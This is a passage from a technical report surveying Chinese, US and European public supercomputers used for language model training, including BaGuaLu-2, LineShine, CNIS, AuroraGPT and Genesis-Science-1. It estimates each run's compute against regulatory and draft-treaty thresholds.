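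BaGuaLu's other two techniques concern the processor. One schedules work across its hundreds of small cores, which share access to the node's memory. The other mixes number formats, using 16 bits for most of the arithmetic and 32 bits where rounding errors would cause problems. BigScience's 104-billion-parameter model kept failing in FP16, a 16-bit format, over several months of attempts. A short test on New Sunway could easily have ended before such failures appeared.

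### What "brain-scale" meant

The abstract of the BaGuaLu paper says that the software "has the capability to train" models with 174 trillion parameters, and compares that number with the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, in a human brain. It gives a training speed only for a 14.5-trillion-parameter model and mentions no finished model of either size.

Tom's Hardware's *China Builds Brain-Scale AI Model Using ExaFLOPS Supercomputer* presented the capability as an achievement, reporting that Chinese scientists had trained a model with 174 trillion parameters and that it could be used for self-driving cars and scientific research. The Decoder was more careful, calling the runs experiments and writing that BaGuaLu might soon produce large trained models.

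The 174 trillion figure mostly reflects how large a model the machine could hold in memory. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, a model of that size takes up 2.8 million gigabytes, or 29 gigabytes on each of 96,000 nodes, not counting intermediate results. Fitting it was a feat of engineering, but total size is a poor guide to the training compute of a mixture-of-experts model. In 2021, for example, another Chinese group trained a model with 10 trillion parameters in ten days on only 512 GPUs.

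If New Sunway had sustained the measured speed, it would have needed about 28 hours to reach the EU's lowest threshold of 10^23 FLOP, and four and a half days to match BLOOM. The machine was therefore fast enough for a serious run by 2022 standards.

*CerebroSim* (2026), a neuroscience project, uses "brain scale" more literally. It simulates a network of neurons with 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a newer Chinese machine. It does not involve language models, although headlines could easily describe it and BaGuaLu in the same words.

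### BaGuaLu-2 and its memory spikes

In *BaGuaLu-2*, Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2026) address a problem in training mixture-of-experts models on thousands of GPUs. During the forward pass, each GPU stores intermediate results for the backward pass. The amount depends on how many tokens the router sends to that GPU's experts, which can't be known in advance.

The load was fairly even in 97.1% of training steps, with the imbalance below 1.2 times the even share. In the other 2.9% it rose as high as 2.6 times, which can fill a GPU's memory and crash the whole job. Zhai and colleagues argue that better routing would not remove these spikes, because routers are adjusted using past text and the next batch may be different. They measured two released models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.7, on five kinds of programming task, and in both the busiest expert changed with the task.

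Existing software handles the problem with a fixed setting. In a test on 512 GPUs, a setting that used nearly all the memory trained a 423-billion-parameter model at 30.0% utilisation but crashed during spikes. Each restart took 284 seconds, as long as 16 ordinary steps. If every spike led to a restart, training would take nearly 50% longer and effective utilisation would be about 20%. A cautious setting, which recalculated every layer's intermediate results, never crashed but reached only 24.6% utilisation.

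BaGuaLu-2 adjusts how it saves memory as it runs. It can recalculate intermediate results, move them to the CPU's memory, or store them as 8-bit numbers. All three take time, and which is fastest depends on the operation. Moving data suits operations that involve a lot of arithmetic, while recalculation suits those limited by memory speed.

BaGuaLu-2 first sets how much memory each piece of a batch may use. In pipeline parallelism, several pieces go through the forward pass before the first backward pass frees any memory, so their intermediate results pile up. The software divides the free memory among the remaining pieces and reserves a minimum for each. If one piece uses more than expected, the following ones get less. Once backward passes begin, each one frees memory for the next piece.

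A spike can still occur when memory is nearly full, but the router chooses the experts before they start work, which leaves BaGuaLu-2 just enough time to switch the affected layer to full recalculation. BaGuaLu-2 hides the time these measures take by interleaving the extra work with useful work on neighbouring pieces of the batch. Its decisions take less than 10 milliseconds per step, out of more than 18 seconds.

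The largest test ran at 2.012 exaflops on 12,288 GPUs, using a model with 1.04 trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active. Zhai and colleagues give the utilisation as 35%, but their figures (12,288 chips, each with a peak of 480 trillion operations per second) work out at 34%. Across eight tests, from 128 GPUs upwards, BaGuaLu-2 was on average 13% to 14% faster than two existing packages. Both packages were designed for dense models, and the team had to adapt one for the comparison. The times for the older packages leave out the human effort of diagnosing a crash, so the practical advantage may be larger.

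This is strong evidence that large mixture-of-experts models can run faster than in Yuan and colleagues' test on Frontier. Better network hardware does not obviously explain the difference. Each node in the Chinese cluster has twice the network bandwidth of a Frontier node, but its chips are two and a half times as fast, so it has slightly less bandwidth per unit of arithmetic. Software and model design probably matter more. Zhai and colleagues chose model dimensions that suited their chips, which is normal practice in industry.

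At the measured speed, the cluster could train the largest model on 15 trillion tokens, the number used for Apertus, in about 18 days without interruptions. That would take 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. But Zhai and colleagues did not publish a learning curve or a finished model. Storing intermediate results in 8 bits could affect what a model learns, and their argument that the software computes correctly covers only the reordering of operations. A longer test would be useful because the Apertus team's use of 8-bit arithmetic went wrong after 300 billion tokens.

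### Which cluster was it?

The BaGuaLu-2 paper says only that the team used a cluster with "our vendor's GPU". *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes training chemistry models on a machine with very similar nodes, which it calls the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer (CNIS).

| | BaGuaLu-2 cluster | CNIS |
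|---|---|---|
| Accelerators per node | 8 | 8 |
| 16-bit peak per accelerator (trillion FLOP/s) | 480 | 470 |
| Memory per accelerator | 64 GB | 64 GB |
| Network links per node | 4 × 400 gigabits per second | 4 × 400 gigabits per second |
| Nodes | 1,536 | 5,632 |
| Accelerators | 12,288 | 45,056 |

The match suggests that both machines use the same chip or closely related ones, and the BaGuaLu-2 team may have run its test on 27% of CNIS. The match is not enough to identify the machine, because a manufacturer can sell the same kind of node to many customers. The peak speeds also differ by 2%, which could be due to rounding or a different version of the chip.

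In describing the hardware, Zhou and colleagues don't name the owner, site or chip maker of CNIS, but they do say that its accelerators run software compatible with ROCm, AMD's programming platform for GPUs. *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (2026), which simulates the steel of nuclear reactor vessels, describes an older Chinese supercomputer, ORISE, which has 28,344 accelerators from the Chinese company Hygon. These also use AMD-style software, and the paper compares them to an AMD chip, the MI60. CNIS could have a later Hygon chip, but this is a guess based on the software.

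If the published figures are right, CNIS has a 16-bit peak of 21 × 10^18 FLOP/s, equal to about 21,400 H100s. That is close to the peak of JUPITER, in Germany, and almost four times that of New Sunway. The CNIS name and the machine's use by the Chinese Academy of Sciences suggest public funding, though a private company could own it and share it with researchers.

### LineShine, a supercomputer without GPUs

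LineShine is much better documented than CNIS. It belongs to the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen. Its chief designer is Lu Yutong, a professor at Sun Yat-sen University, according to the university's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026). LineShine entered the Top500 list in first place in June 2026 and was still first in November. It ran the list's FP64 test at 2.198 exaflops, ahead of El Capitan at 1.809, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

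Each node contains two general-purpose LX2 processors with 304 cores each. The cores include circuits for multiplying matrices, so the chip can train AI models without a separate accelerator. In *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026), Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist who helped to found the Top500 list, gives each processor's peak speed as 60.3 trillion operations per second in FP64 and 241.2 trillion in FP16. At 16-bit work, an LX2 is about a quarter as fast as an H100 and 18 times as fast as Fugaku's processor. Dongarra says that the chip's manufacturer and the process used to make it are not stated.

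The whole LineShine machine has a 16-bit peak of about 11 exaflops, equal to that of 11,000 H100s. The GH200s in Alps have nearly the same total, 10.6 exaflops, although Alps is tenth on the Top500 list and ran the FP64 test at a fifth of LineShine's speed. Alps compares better in 16-bit arithmetic because a GH200 is far faster in 16-bit than in 64-bit, while an LX2 is only four times as fast.

A second benchmark, HPL-MxP, gives a better idea of LineShine's speed at lower precision. It solves the same kind of equations as the main Top500 test but does most of the work in shorter numbers, then corrects the result to 64-bit accuracy. LineShine came fourth at 7.92 exaflops, behind El Capitan (16.7), Aurora (11.6) and Frontier (11.4). Experts interviewed by Reuters warned that LineShine's rank should be kept separate from its performance on AI (Tech Wire Asia, 2026). HPL-MxP is still a test of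 linear equations, and a chip that multiplies large matrices well can be slower at the other computations in a language model.

Even the size of LineShine varies between sources. *Extreme-Scale Atomistic Simulation of Real-Temperature Magnetic Skyrmion Dynamics by Coupled Spin-Lattice Modeling* (2026) reports runs on up to 20,480 nodes, which Zhou and colleagues call the full machine. *CerebroSim* gives 22,680 nodes, exactly the number implied by the core count on the Top500 list. Wccftech's *China’s LineShine Supercomputer To Hit 2 ExaFlops With 47,000 CPUs* implies about 23,500. The centre may have added nodes during 2026 or kept some out of the early runs. Depending on the node count, the 16-bit peak is between 9.9 and 11.3 exaflops.

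### AI training on LineShine and CNIS

Dongarra's report lists LineShine's main applications, which include climate forecasts, drug screening, earthquake simulation and several kinds of AI for science, but not language model training. Wccftech mentions a test of how fast one LineShine processor handles a DeepSeek model, but this probably involved running the model, not training it. LineShine does have some of the software useful for training. It supports PyTorch, the usual programming framework for AI, and Dongarra reports new code that makes attention, the step that relates tokens to each other, about 14 times as fast on average as the best earlier code.

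The closest work to language model training on LineShine is by Zhou and colleagues, including Lu. Their models predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces between them. Like many language models, they use attention and a mixture of experts, but they need 32-bit numbers for accuracy, and training them takes an extra round of backward passes. The largest has 11.5 billion parameters, 2.9 billion of them active.

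This model trained at up to 1.2 exaflops on LineShine, or 24% of the machine's 32-bit peak, and up to 1.05 exaflops on CNIS, or 36%. Weak-scaling efficiency was 90% or more on both machines. With a fixed batch size, efficiency fell to 51% on LineShine and 54% on CNIS when the job grew from an eighth of the machine to all of it. As on Frontier, using the whole machine efficiently required larger batches.

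Training on LineShine required a lot of new software. PyTorch normally relies on a GPU to exchange data during calculations, and its CPU version has no equivalent. Zhou and colleagues therefore divided the processor's cores by task. In each group of 38, they assigned 32 to calculation, five to communication and one to the operating system.

Memory was the other difficulty, because each LX2 has only 32 gigabytes of fast memory and 256 gigabytes of slower memory. The software therefore has to fetch the next layer's data while the chip works on the current one. These changes and faster code for the main operations cut the time for a training step from 40.7 seconds to 8.1. A team training a language model would face the same obstacles but could reuse much of this work.

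Zhou and colleagues fully trained only their smallest model, with 1.1 billion parameters, citing limited time and computing resources. They used the two larger models only for scaling tests. By their operation count, training the largest model on the whole dataset once would take 4.7 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 11 hours on all of LineShine at its best measured speed, though training might need several passes. The team had the full machine for tests, but evidently not for long enough to finish training this model.

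Machine Heart's *Domestic Supercomputer Hits 2.16 EFLOP/s, Enabling 10,000× Remote‑Sensing Compression* describes a model that learns to compress satellite images. Researchers from Tsinghua, Sun Yat-sen University, the National University of Singapore and the Shenzhen centre trained it on up to 20,480 LineShine nodes, sustaining 1.54 exaflops and reaching 2.16 at most. If the training used 16-bit numbers throughout, those speeds are about 16% and 22% of the hardware's peak. The higher speed is slightly above BaGuaLu-2's, on hardware with 1.7 times the 16-bit capacity. Image compression is a different workload, so these results give only a rough idea of how fast a language model would train.

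### Machines without names or rankings

Submission to the Top500 list is voluntary. Before LineShine's entry, China had not submitted a result for the main test since 2019, according to Jon Peddie Research (2026). Tom's Hardware called the entry a deliberate change of approach after years in which the country's fastest machines were absent from the rankings. However, TOP500 (2026) noted in its November edition that no other big system from China had been reported.

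The table compares the four Chinese systems, using 22,680 nodes for LineShine. The H100 equivalents are based on 16-bit peak speed alone.

| System | Processors or accelerators | 16-bit peak (10^18 FLOP/s) | H100 equivalents | Top500 rank, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Sunway | 102,400 | 5.7 | 5,700 | unlisted |
| BaGuaLu-2 cluster | 12,288 | 5.9 | 6,000 | unknown |
| LineShine | 45,360 | 10.9 | 11,100 | 1 |
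| CNIS | 45,056 | 21.2 | 21,400 | unlisted |

CNIS, the machine with the most 16-bit capacity, is therefore missing from the Top500. Its FP64 peak is about 1.5 exaflops, which would probably put it between fourth and sixth place if its owner submitted a result. An estimate of China's public AI capacity based on the Top500 would include LineShine but leave out CNIS, which is nearly twice as fast at 16-bit precision.

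Scientific papers provide some of the missing information. Guo and colleagues' August 2025 paper on burning rocket fuel describes a 256-node "LS pilot system" with LX2 processors, eight months before the Shenzhen centre unveiled LineShine. *Matrix-PIC*, a plasma physics paper from January 2026, describes the same system. If the pilot's chips were as fast as those in the final version, it had a 16-bit peak equal to about 125 H100s, nearly eight times the limit for unmonitored hardware in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. The reactor steel paper mentions another machine, Tecorigin, with 4,096 Chinese accelerators and a 16-bit peak of 1.31 exaflops.

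Papers like these can reveal a chip's speed and memory, the number of chips in one system and the performance a team achieved. They give a lower bound on what a country has built. They rarely report how many hours of AI training a machine does in a year or who else uses it. A paper that doesn't identify a cluster's owner or address is of limited use to an inspector, even if it describes the network precisely.

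The published cases probably understate the amount of training. Researchers write papers when they have a new method or want to enter a competition, and they have little reason to write about a routine run. Dongarra counts 14 submissions for the 2026 Gordon Bell prizes that used LineShine, which helps explain why so much is known about a machine only months old. Zhai and colleagues mention in passing that they see memory spikes when training on clusters with "tens of thousands of GPUs". The phrase may be imprecise, but it suggests they have used larger systems than the one they tested. The cases here also leave out other state machines, such as the Tianhe supercomputers and those at Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen.

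It is just as easy to overcount. A reader who took the press reports of BaGuaLu literally would wrongly credit New Sunway with a trained model of 174 trillion parameters. Adding the BaGuaLu-2 cluster to CNIS would give 57,344 accelerators, which is 27% too many if the cluster is part of CNIS. If a company owns the cluster, its chips should not count as public capacity at all. Two of the BaGuaLu-2 researchers also work for a company, Qingcheng.AI, and state research programmes funded the project, but these facts don't establish who owns the hardware.

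## Announced projects and what came of them: AuroraGPT and the Genesis Mission

In 2023, Argonne National Laboratory and Intel announced that they would build science models with a trillion parameters on Aurora. The largest language model that Argonne's own team had reported finishing on Aurora by August 2026 had about 7 billion parameters. The US government has since announced another trillion-parameter science model, Genesis-Science-1. This time a company is responsible for training the model, and neither the company nor the government has named the computer.

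### From a trillion parameters to 7 billion

SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Intel disclosed in November 2023 that Aurora had run a trillion-parameter model on 64 nodes, and four such models at once on 256 nodes. TechRadar's *The GPT to rule them all* stated that training had just begun. However, Thompson (2024), who tracks new language models, quotes the trade publication HPCwire as reporting that Argonne and Intel were still testing the hardware and had not started full training.

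The 64-node result mainly showed that a trillion-parameter model fits in memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model takes up 16 terabytes. The GPUs in 64 Aurora nodes hold 49 terabytes, which leaves room for intermediate results.

TechRadar also relayed an estimate that training could take months, starting on 256 nodes and expanding later. Argonne's planning figures allow a check. Slides by Foster (2024), one of the project's leaders, put the practical 16-bit speed of one tile (half of an Aurora GPU) at 180 trillion operations per second and assume that language model training would reach 40% of that. A dense trillion-parameter model with 20 tokens per parameter, about the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling laws suggested for BLOOM, needs 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. At the planned speed, this would take 17 years on 256 nodes and five months on all of Aurora. "Months" was realistic only if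 one project could have the whole machine. (The slides give Aurora's total speed as 22.9 TF/s. The multiplication comes to 22.9 exaflops, a million times more.)

The project formally began in March 2024, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Project Overview*. Foster's slides listed models ranging from 1.5 billion to a trillion parameters, with advanced scientific models due in 2025 or 2026. By July, Thompson reports, the immediate plan was for three 7-billion-parameter models. One would test the GPUs, one would be the standard Aurora model, and one would add scientific data. The data team was to collect more than 20 trillion tokens of scientific text and structured data.

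In August 2024, Thakur (2024), in *AuroraGPT*, described the goal as building the infrastructure and expertise to train, evaluate and deploy such models. A team can achieve that with small models. But Argonne did not drop the larger sizes. The project also won time through INCITE, a Department of Energy programme that grants large shares of its biggest machines, and its project page, ALCF's *AuroraGPT*, still gives the aim as models of 8 billion to 400 billion parameters or more. (ALCF is Argonne's computing facility.)

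### What Argonne trained

Argonne completed a 7-billion-parameter model. *AuroraGPT* (Foreman, 2025) shows its learning curve over 2 trillion tokens on 64 nodes, as many as in the trillion-parameter test. The team adapted Meta's Llama 3 design, changing the sizes of the inner layers to suit Intel's chips (ALCF case study, *AuroraGPT*). The formula gives 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP for 7 billion parameters. Argonne lists only 5.93 billion parameters for a chat version on Hugging Face, which would lower the total to 7.1 × 10^22 FLOP.

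Few people seem to use it. Its Hugging Face page showed 26 downloads in a month. *AuroraGPT* (Thakur, 2025) lists four AuroraGPT variants among about 30 models on an internal service that was then open only to Argonne staff and users of its computing facility. The service also offered much larger models from Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI. None of the four carries the science label from the 2024 plan, and there is no sign that Argonne finished a separate science model.

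The project's longest run, described in *Production Pre-Training at Scale* (Foreman, Nichols and colleagues, 2026), trained a smaller model of 2 billion parameters on 7.77 trillion tokens, or more than 3,900 tokens per parameter. It used 3,072 tiles, as many as Vooturi and colleagues used for each of their two finished Mula models. The training data came from public collections of general text, followed by maths and code, and the scientific collection from the original plan does not appear among them.

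*Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) lists the state of the later runs in August. The table also includes the 7-billion-parameter model and gives training compute, calculated with the standard formula.

| Model | Nodes | Tokens so far | Training compute so far (FLOP) | Status, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 64 | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | complete |
| 2 billion, first software | 256 | 7.77 trillion | 9.3 × 10^22 | complete |
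| 2 billion, new software | 256 | 4.67 trillion | 5.6 × 10^22 | complete |
| 20 billion | 512 | 605 billion | 7.3 × 10^22 | 13% done |
| 20 billion | 256 | 159 billion | 1.9 × 10^22 | 3% done |
| 80 billion | 512 | under 1 billion | about 3 × 10^20 | failed after 14 steps |

None of the finished runs reaches the EU's lowest threshold of 10^23 FLOP, although the longest comes close. Training the first 20-billion-parameter model on its full 4.67 trillion tokens would take 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP, well above the threshold and about 1.4 times as much as BLOOM.

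Foreman gives a utilisation of 17% to 22% for the 20-billion-parameter models. If that is a share of the usual peak of 229 trillion operations per second per tile, 512 nodes, less than 5% of Aurora, could finish that run's remaining tokens in about 20 days of uninterrupted training. Raw speed therefore does not explain why the run was only 13% done. The team needed uninterrupted time on a small part of the machine and was not getting it.

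### Why the larger models fell behind

Some of the delay came from an error that the usual measurements did not reveal. The early runs on the new software stored the main copy of the parameters in BF16, which can only represent steps of about 0.008 near 1.0. One group of parameters, which rescales the signals between layers, starts at exactly 1.0. Its updates were only about 0.000016 per training step, so rounding erased all of them. Most other parameters start near 0.02, where BF16 can represent much smaller steps, and they trained normally.

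The model's score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, stayed at about 27%, little better than guessing, for more than 17,000 steps, even though its prediction error kept falling as it would in a healthy run. Foreman and colleagues then switched the main copy to 32-bit numbers. With this fix, a 20-billion-parameter model's score rose from 27% to 44% within 800 steps and later reached about 69%.

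The 80-billion-parameter model failed much sooner. The team tried three optimisers, and all three produced invalid numbers, after 5, 9 and 14 steps. The last attempt used about 6,100 node-hours. In June, Foreman and colleagues were unsure whether the optimisers or the number format, BF16, caused the failures. By August, Foreman blamed the limits of BF16 with very wide layers and proposed raising the learning rate more slowly and capping the size of each correction.

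Bad nodes also ended at least five of the project's jobs in one two-week period. Some jobs stopped without an error message and sat idle until their time ran out. The team wrote a tool that kills a job after a set period with no sign of progress, replaces any suspect node and restarts the job. On a Friday evening in May 2026, with nobody watching, it restarted a stalled job half an hour after the last sign of progress.

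Facility policy was another obstacle, because INCITE favours jobs that use at least 20% of a machine, or about 2,000 nodes on Aurora. Foreman and colleagues warn that training a small model on that many nodes runs into the same batch-size limit as on Frontier.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads it and aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade, mainly by using AI. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reports that the department announced the first 278 projects in July 2026, and that the White House science adviser put federal commitments at more than $5 billion.

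Very little of this concerns language model training. The mission's stated challenges include the power grid, chronic disease, biological threats and weapons design, and it also covers quantum computers. Dividing $5 billion by the price of a GPU would therefore not give a useful estimate of training capacity. The source of the money is also in dispute. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), the mission's director, Darío Gil, rejects reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis.

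Part of the programme could eventually make large runs easier. The Department of Energy has funded an American Science Cloud and a consortium for AI models, according to its *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*. ALCF's *Genesis Mission* states that the cloud will connect the department's computers, data and experimental facilities, and that scientists will be able to train large models on it.

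For general-purpose models, however, the department has turned to companies. In May 2026, Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reported that the start-up Reflection AI would supply open models to the national laboratories. In July, the department partnered with Arcee AI, another American developer of open models, to build an open model specifically for science.

### Genesis-Science-1

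Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) describes the planned model as "trillion-parameter-class". The model is meant to carry out long scientific computing tasks, such as modernising old code or recovering a simulation that stopped halfway. Arcee is responsible for training, and the national laboratories supply data, choose realistic tasks and judge the results.

In the Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1*, Gil presented the model as a way to put the country's "laboratories, our data, our computing" to work. But government computing seems to play little part in the main training run. One of Arcee's two announcements describes the company as already having the compute. The fuller one, *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research*, says that Arcee "will secure" it. Neither names a site. The department's Argonne-hosted portal for contributors also invited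 offers of additional training capacity, so the arrangements may not have been final.

Arcee's previous large model, Trinity Large, gives some idea of the likely hardware and scale. NVIDIA reports that Arcee trained it on 2,048 Blackwell Ultra GPUs. It has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Arcee has not published the number of active parameters or training tokens for Genesis-Science-1. If it has a trillion parameters, the same share of active parameters and the same number of training tokens, its training would take about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, half as much as Apertus. More active parameters or more tokens could easily double that.

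Arcee set a tight schedule, with offers of pretraining data first due by 6 August and delivery two weeks later. By the time the Department of Energy (2026) launched its wider open-models programme on 7 August, the deadline for offers had moved to 14 August. Selected contributors of data for the later stages of training had until mid-September to deliver. Arcee still promised to release the model, with a technical report, before the end of the year, but there was no sign of a release by early December 2026.

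If the model appears, it will count as a company run on private hardware unless Arcee reports using a public machine. People could easily assume it was trained on Aurora or Frontier because of its name and government partner.

### Machines that companies help pay for

The department's next computers raise a similar problem, because companies are paying for some of them and will use part of the computing time. The table shows the plans that the laboratories and their partners announced in October 2025.

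| Machine | Laboratory | Chips | Planned date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | first half of 2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | not given |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD MI355X | early 2026 |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X | delivery in 2028, users in 2029 |
| Mission | Los Alamos | Nvidia Vera Rubin | 2027 |
| Vision | Los Alamos | Nvidia Vera Rubin | not given |

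Solstice would be far larger than any public machine described so far. Nvidia advertised a combined AI performance of 2,200 exaflops for Solstice and Equinox, or 20 × 10^15 operations per second per chip. That matches Blackwell's rating for 4-bit numbers with a shortcut that skips zeros. In BF16, each chip reaches about 2.5 × 10^15, an eighth as much. At that rate and 40% utilisation, Solstice would do 10^20 useful operations per second and pass California's threshold of 10^26 operations in under 12 days.

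The government is buying Mission in the traditional way, for its own work simulating nuclear weapons. Lux and Discovery belong to a $1 billion partnership between the department and AMD. The department hosts the machines, the companies contribute hardware and capital, and both sides share the computing time. Nvidia and Oracle are building Solstice under a similar model with industry investment. The October announcements did not specify how the computing time would be divided.

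Solstice might not count as a public supercomputer, because companies might own it and pay for most of it, although it would stand on the grounds of a national laboratory. If companies receive half of its time, the government would have 100,000 chips in a count by location but the equivalent of 50,000 in a count by use. A company could also train a commercial model in a building that outsiders associate with physics. For an agreement that limits training, the safest course is to count all the chips at the site and record separately who controls the computing time.

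Conversely, some public support for scientists comes as private computing, which would not appear in a list of public machines. Microsoft has promised Genesis researchers $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years, according to Burt. At an assumed $4 per GPU-hour, that would buy 10 million GPU-hours, about as many as CSCS contributed to Apertus and its related models.

Other governments also plan to build AI computing facilities. The European Commission wants companies to help finance several "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Japan's RIKEN announced two much smaller machines in 2025, with a total of 2,140 Blackwell GPUs.

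### Marin: an open run on donated chips

Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, is instead using donated computing time to train a large academic model. Open Athena, the non-profit organisation that employs Marin's engineers, announced the start of a 535-billion-parameter run on 2 September 2026 in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife Lori donated the computing time. Marin's earlier models ran on chips that Google donated.

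The new model is a mixture of experts with 23 billion active parameters, and the plan is to train it on 18 trillion tokens:

6 × 23 × 10^9 parameters × 18 × 10^12 tokens ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

That is more than six times BLOOM's total and about 27 times that of the longest AuroraGPT run. Open Athena calls it the largest open and live training run in history, and anyone can follow its progress online. Apertus took about two and a half times as much compute, so the claim can be true only if it refers to the number of parameters or to runs tracked live.

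Pretraining was due to finish on 1 December. To do 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, a cluster needs to sustain about 3.2 × 10^17 useful operations per second. About 800 H100s could do this at 40% utilisation, or 1,600 at 20%, which may be more realistic for a mixture of experts. The higher number is equal to 15% of the GH200s in Alps. Several public machines therefore have enough chips for a run of this size, but the run also needs three months of steady access to them, which Marin's donor provided.

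Marin also predicted the finished model's score on Paloma, a standard test of how well a model predicts text, and published the prediction before the result was known. The team based it on runs 300 times smaller. Anyone will be able to see from the public record if training stalls or the model learns badly.

### How well announcements predicted finished runs

The 2023 announcement of a trillion-parameter model was a very poor forecast. Training a dense model of that size on 20 trillion tokens would have needed about 1,300 times as much compute as the longest run Argonne completed. Argonne came closer to meeting its smaller plans of 2024. It finished at least one 7-billion-parameter model, but there is no sign of a public release of a model with 20 billion parameters or more.

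Unlike AuroraGPT, BLOOM and Apertus met or exceeded their plans. Both teams knew which machine they would use and roughly how long they would have it. In 2023, Argonne and Intel had a target parameter count for AuroraGPT, but their machine was still being installed.

This suggests that an announcement deserves more weight when it gives a token count, a reserved block of machine time and an end date. The evidence for this rule is thin, because it comes from a handful of projects and most teams never publish an account of a plan they abandoned. AuroraGPT's engineers were unusual in describing their failures in detail. Marin's announcement was fairly strong by the same standard, because it gave a model design, a token count, a donor and a date. Genesis-Science-1 has a release date and a total size, but Arcee has yet to publish the number of active parameters, the amount of text or the location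 of the chips. Without those details, even a finished model might add no evidence of what public machines can do.

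## How much of a public machine one training run can get

A national supercomputer may have enough chips for a very large training run, but a single project usually gets only a few per cent of the machine's hours in a year. The French model Lucie 7B is a useful example because its machine time and amount of training are both public. Léobet and colleagues put the machine time at 574,564 GPU-hours, spread over about three months. Lucie trained on the newest partition (a separately managed part) of the Jean Zay supercomputer, which has 1,456 H100s. If these ran every hour of the year, they would supply 12.75 million GPU-hours. Lucie used 4.5% of that, or 5% of the 11.39 million hours that users actually use in a year.

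At 40% utilisation, the partition's full annual budget would be enough for a run well above the EU's 10^25 threshold:

12.75 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Lucie's training run got much less computation out of its hours. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) gives the model's exact size as 6.7 billion parameters and the length of the main training phase as 3.1 trillion tokens. That comes to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly above the EU's lowest threshold. Léobet and colleagues' count of 2.3 trillion tokens would put the run just below that threshold, but it is the size of the text collection before repeats. The developers trained the model three times on some of the better sources, such as Wikipedia.

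The main phase of Lucie's training took about 500,000 GPU-hours, so the chips ran at about 7% of their peak. At BLOOM's 32%, the same training would have needed about 110,000 GPU-hours. The way the developers split the model may partly explain the low rate. They chose their settings after small tests on older A100s, then spread each copy of a fairly small model over 16 H100s. An inspector who converted Lucie's GPU-hours to FLOP assuming 40% of peak would get 8.2 × 10^23, nearly seven times too much.

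### Grants in the United States

INCITE distributes 60% of the available time on Frontier, Aurora and Polaris, a smaller machine at Argonne. For 2026 it divided this time among 75 projects, according to Oak Ridge's computing facility (OLCF, 2026). Applicants had asked for more than 141 million node-hours (a node-hour is one whole node for one hour). Even if Frontier and Aurora ran nonstop all year, 60% of their time would be only about 105 million node-hours, and Polaris adds little.

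ExecutiveGov (2025) reported that the usual award is 500,000 to 1,000,000 node-hours on Frontier or Aurora. For 2026, AuroraGPT received 3 million node-hours on Aurora (INCITE, 2026), or 3.2% of the machine's total for the year. At 40% utilisation, that grant would provide 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The project had 770,000 node-hours on Aurora the year before, according to Argonne National Laboratory.

AuroraGPT's larger models have reached about 20% utilisation, which would halve the estimate to 6 × 10^24 FLOP. All the runs Foreman listed in August 2026 total about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 6% of that, and some predate the grant. A grant also has to cover failed runs, tests and fine-tuning, so no single model gets all of it.

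Two other language model projects have 2026 grants on Frontier. One, led from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, trains models on the health records of American veterans. It has 700,000 node-hours on Frontier and 100,000 on Aurora. HPCwire's *INCITE Program Awards Supercomputing Time to 75 High-Impact Projects* lists an earlier award of 200,000 node-hours on Frontier. The team has trained models with 1.6 and 13.6 billion parameters, but they can process only 4,096 tokens at a time, while an average patient's history is more than 126,000 tokens long. The new grant is for a 100-billion-parameter model that can process longer records.

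The other project, at Oak Ridge, has 750,000 node-hours to teach Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, about networks of genes and proteins. The team plans only to fine-tune the model, although the INCITE summary uses the word "train".

Even a 500,000-node-hour award on Frontier would allow 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation, just above the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Most published speed tests of large language models on Frontier fell short of 40% utilisation, but a treaty inspector still could not dismiss an ordinary science grant as too small to matter.

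### Grants in Europe and Japan

Europe's largest machines belong partly or wholly to EuroHPC, a body through which the EU and its member countries buy supercomputers. In December 2025 EuroHPC gave more than 10 million GPU-hours to OpenEuroLLM, a consortium building open models for all the EU's official languages. OpenEuroLLM (2025) says the hours are spread over LUMI, Leonardo, JUPITER and MareNostrum 5, but doesn't give the number on each. The total compute depends heavily on the split. At 40% utilisation, 10 million GPU-hours would provide 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP if all were on JUPITER, 4.5 × 10^24 if all were on Leonardo, and 2.8 × 10^24 if all were on LUMI and each GPU-hour there covers half a card.

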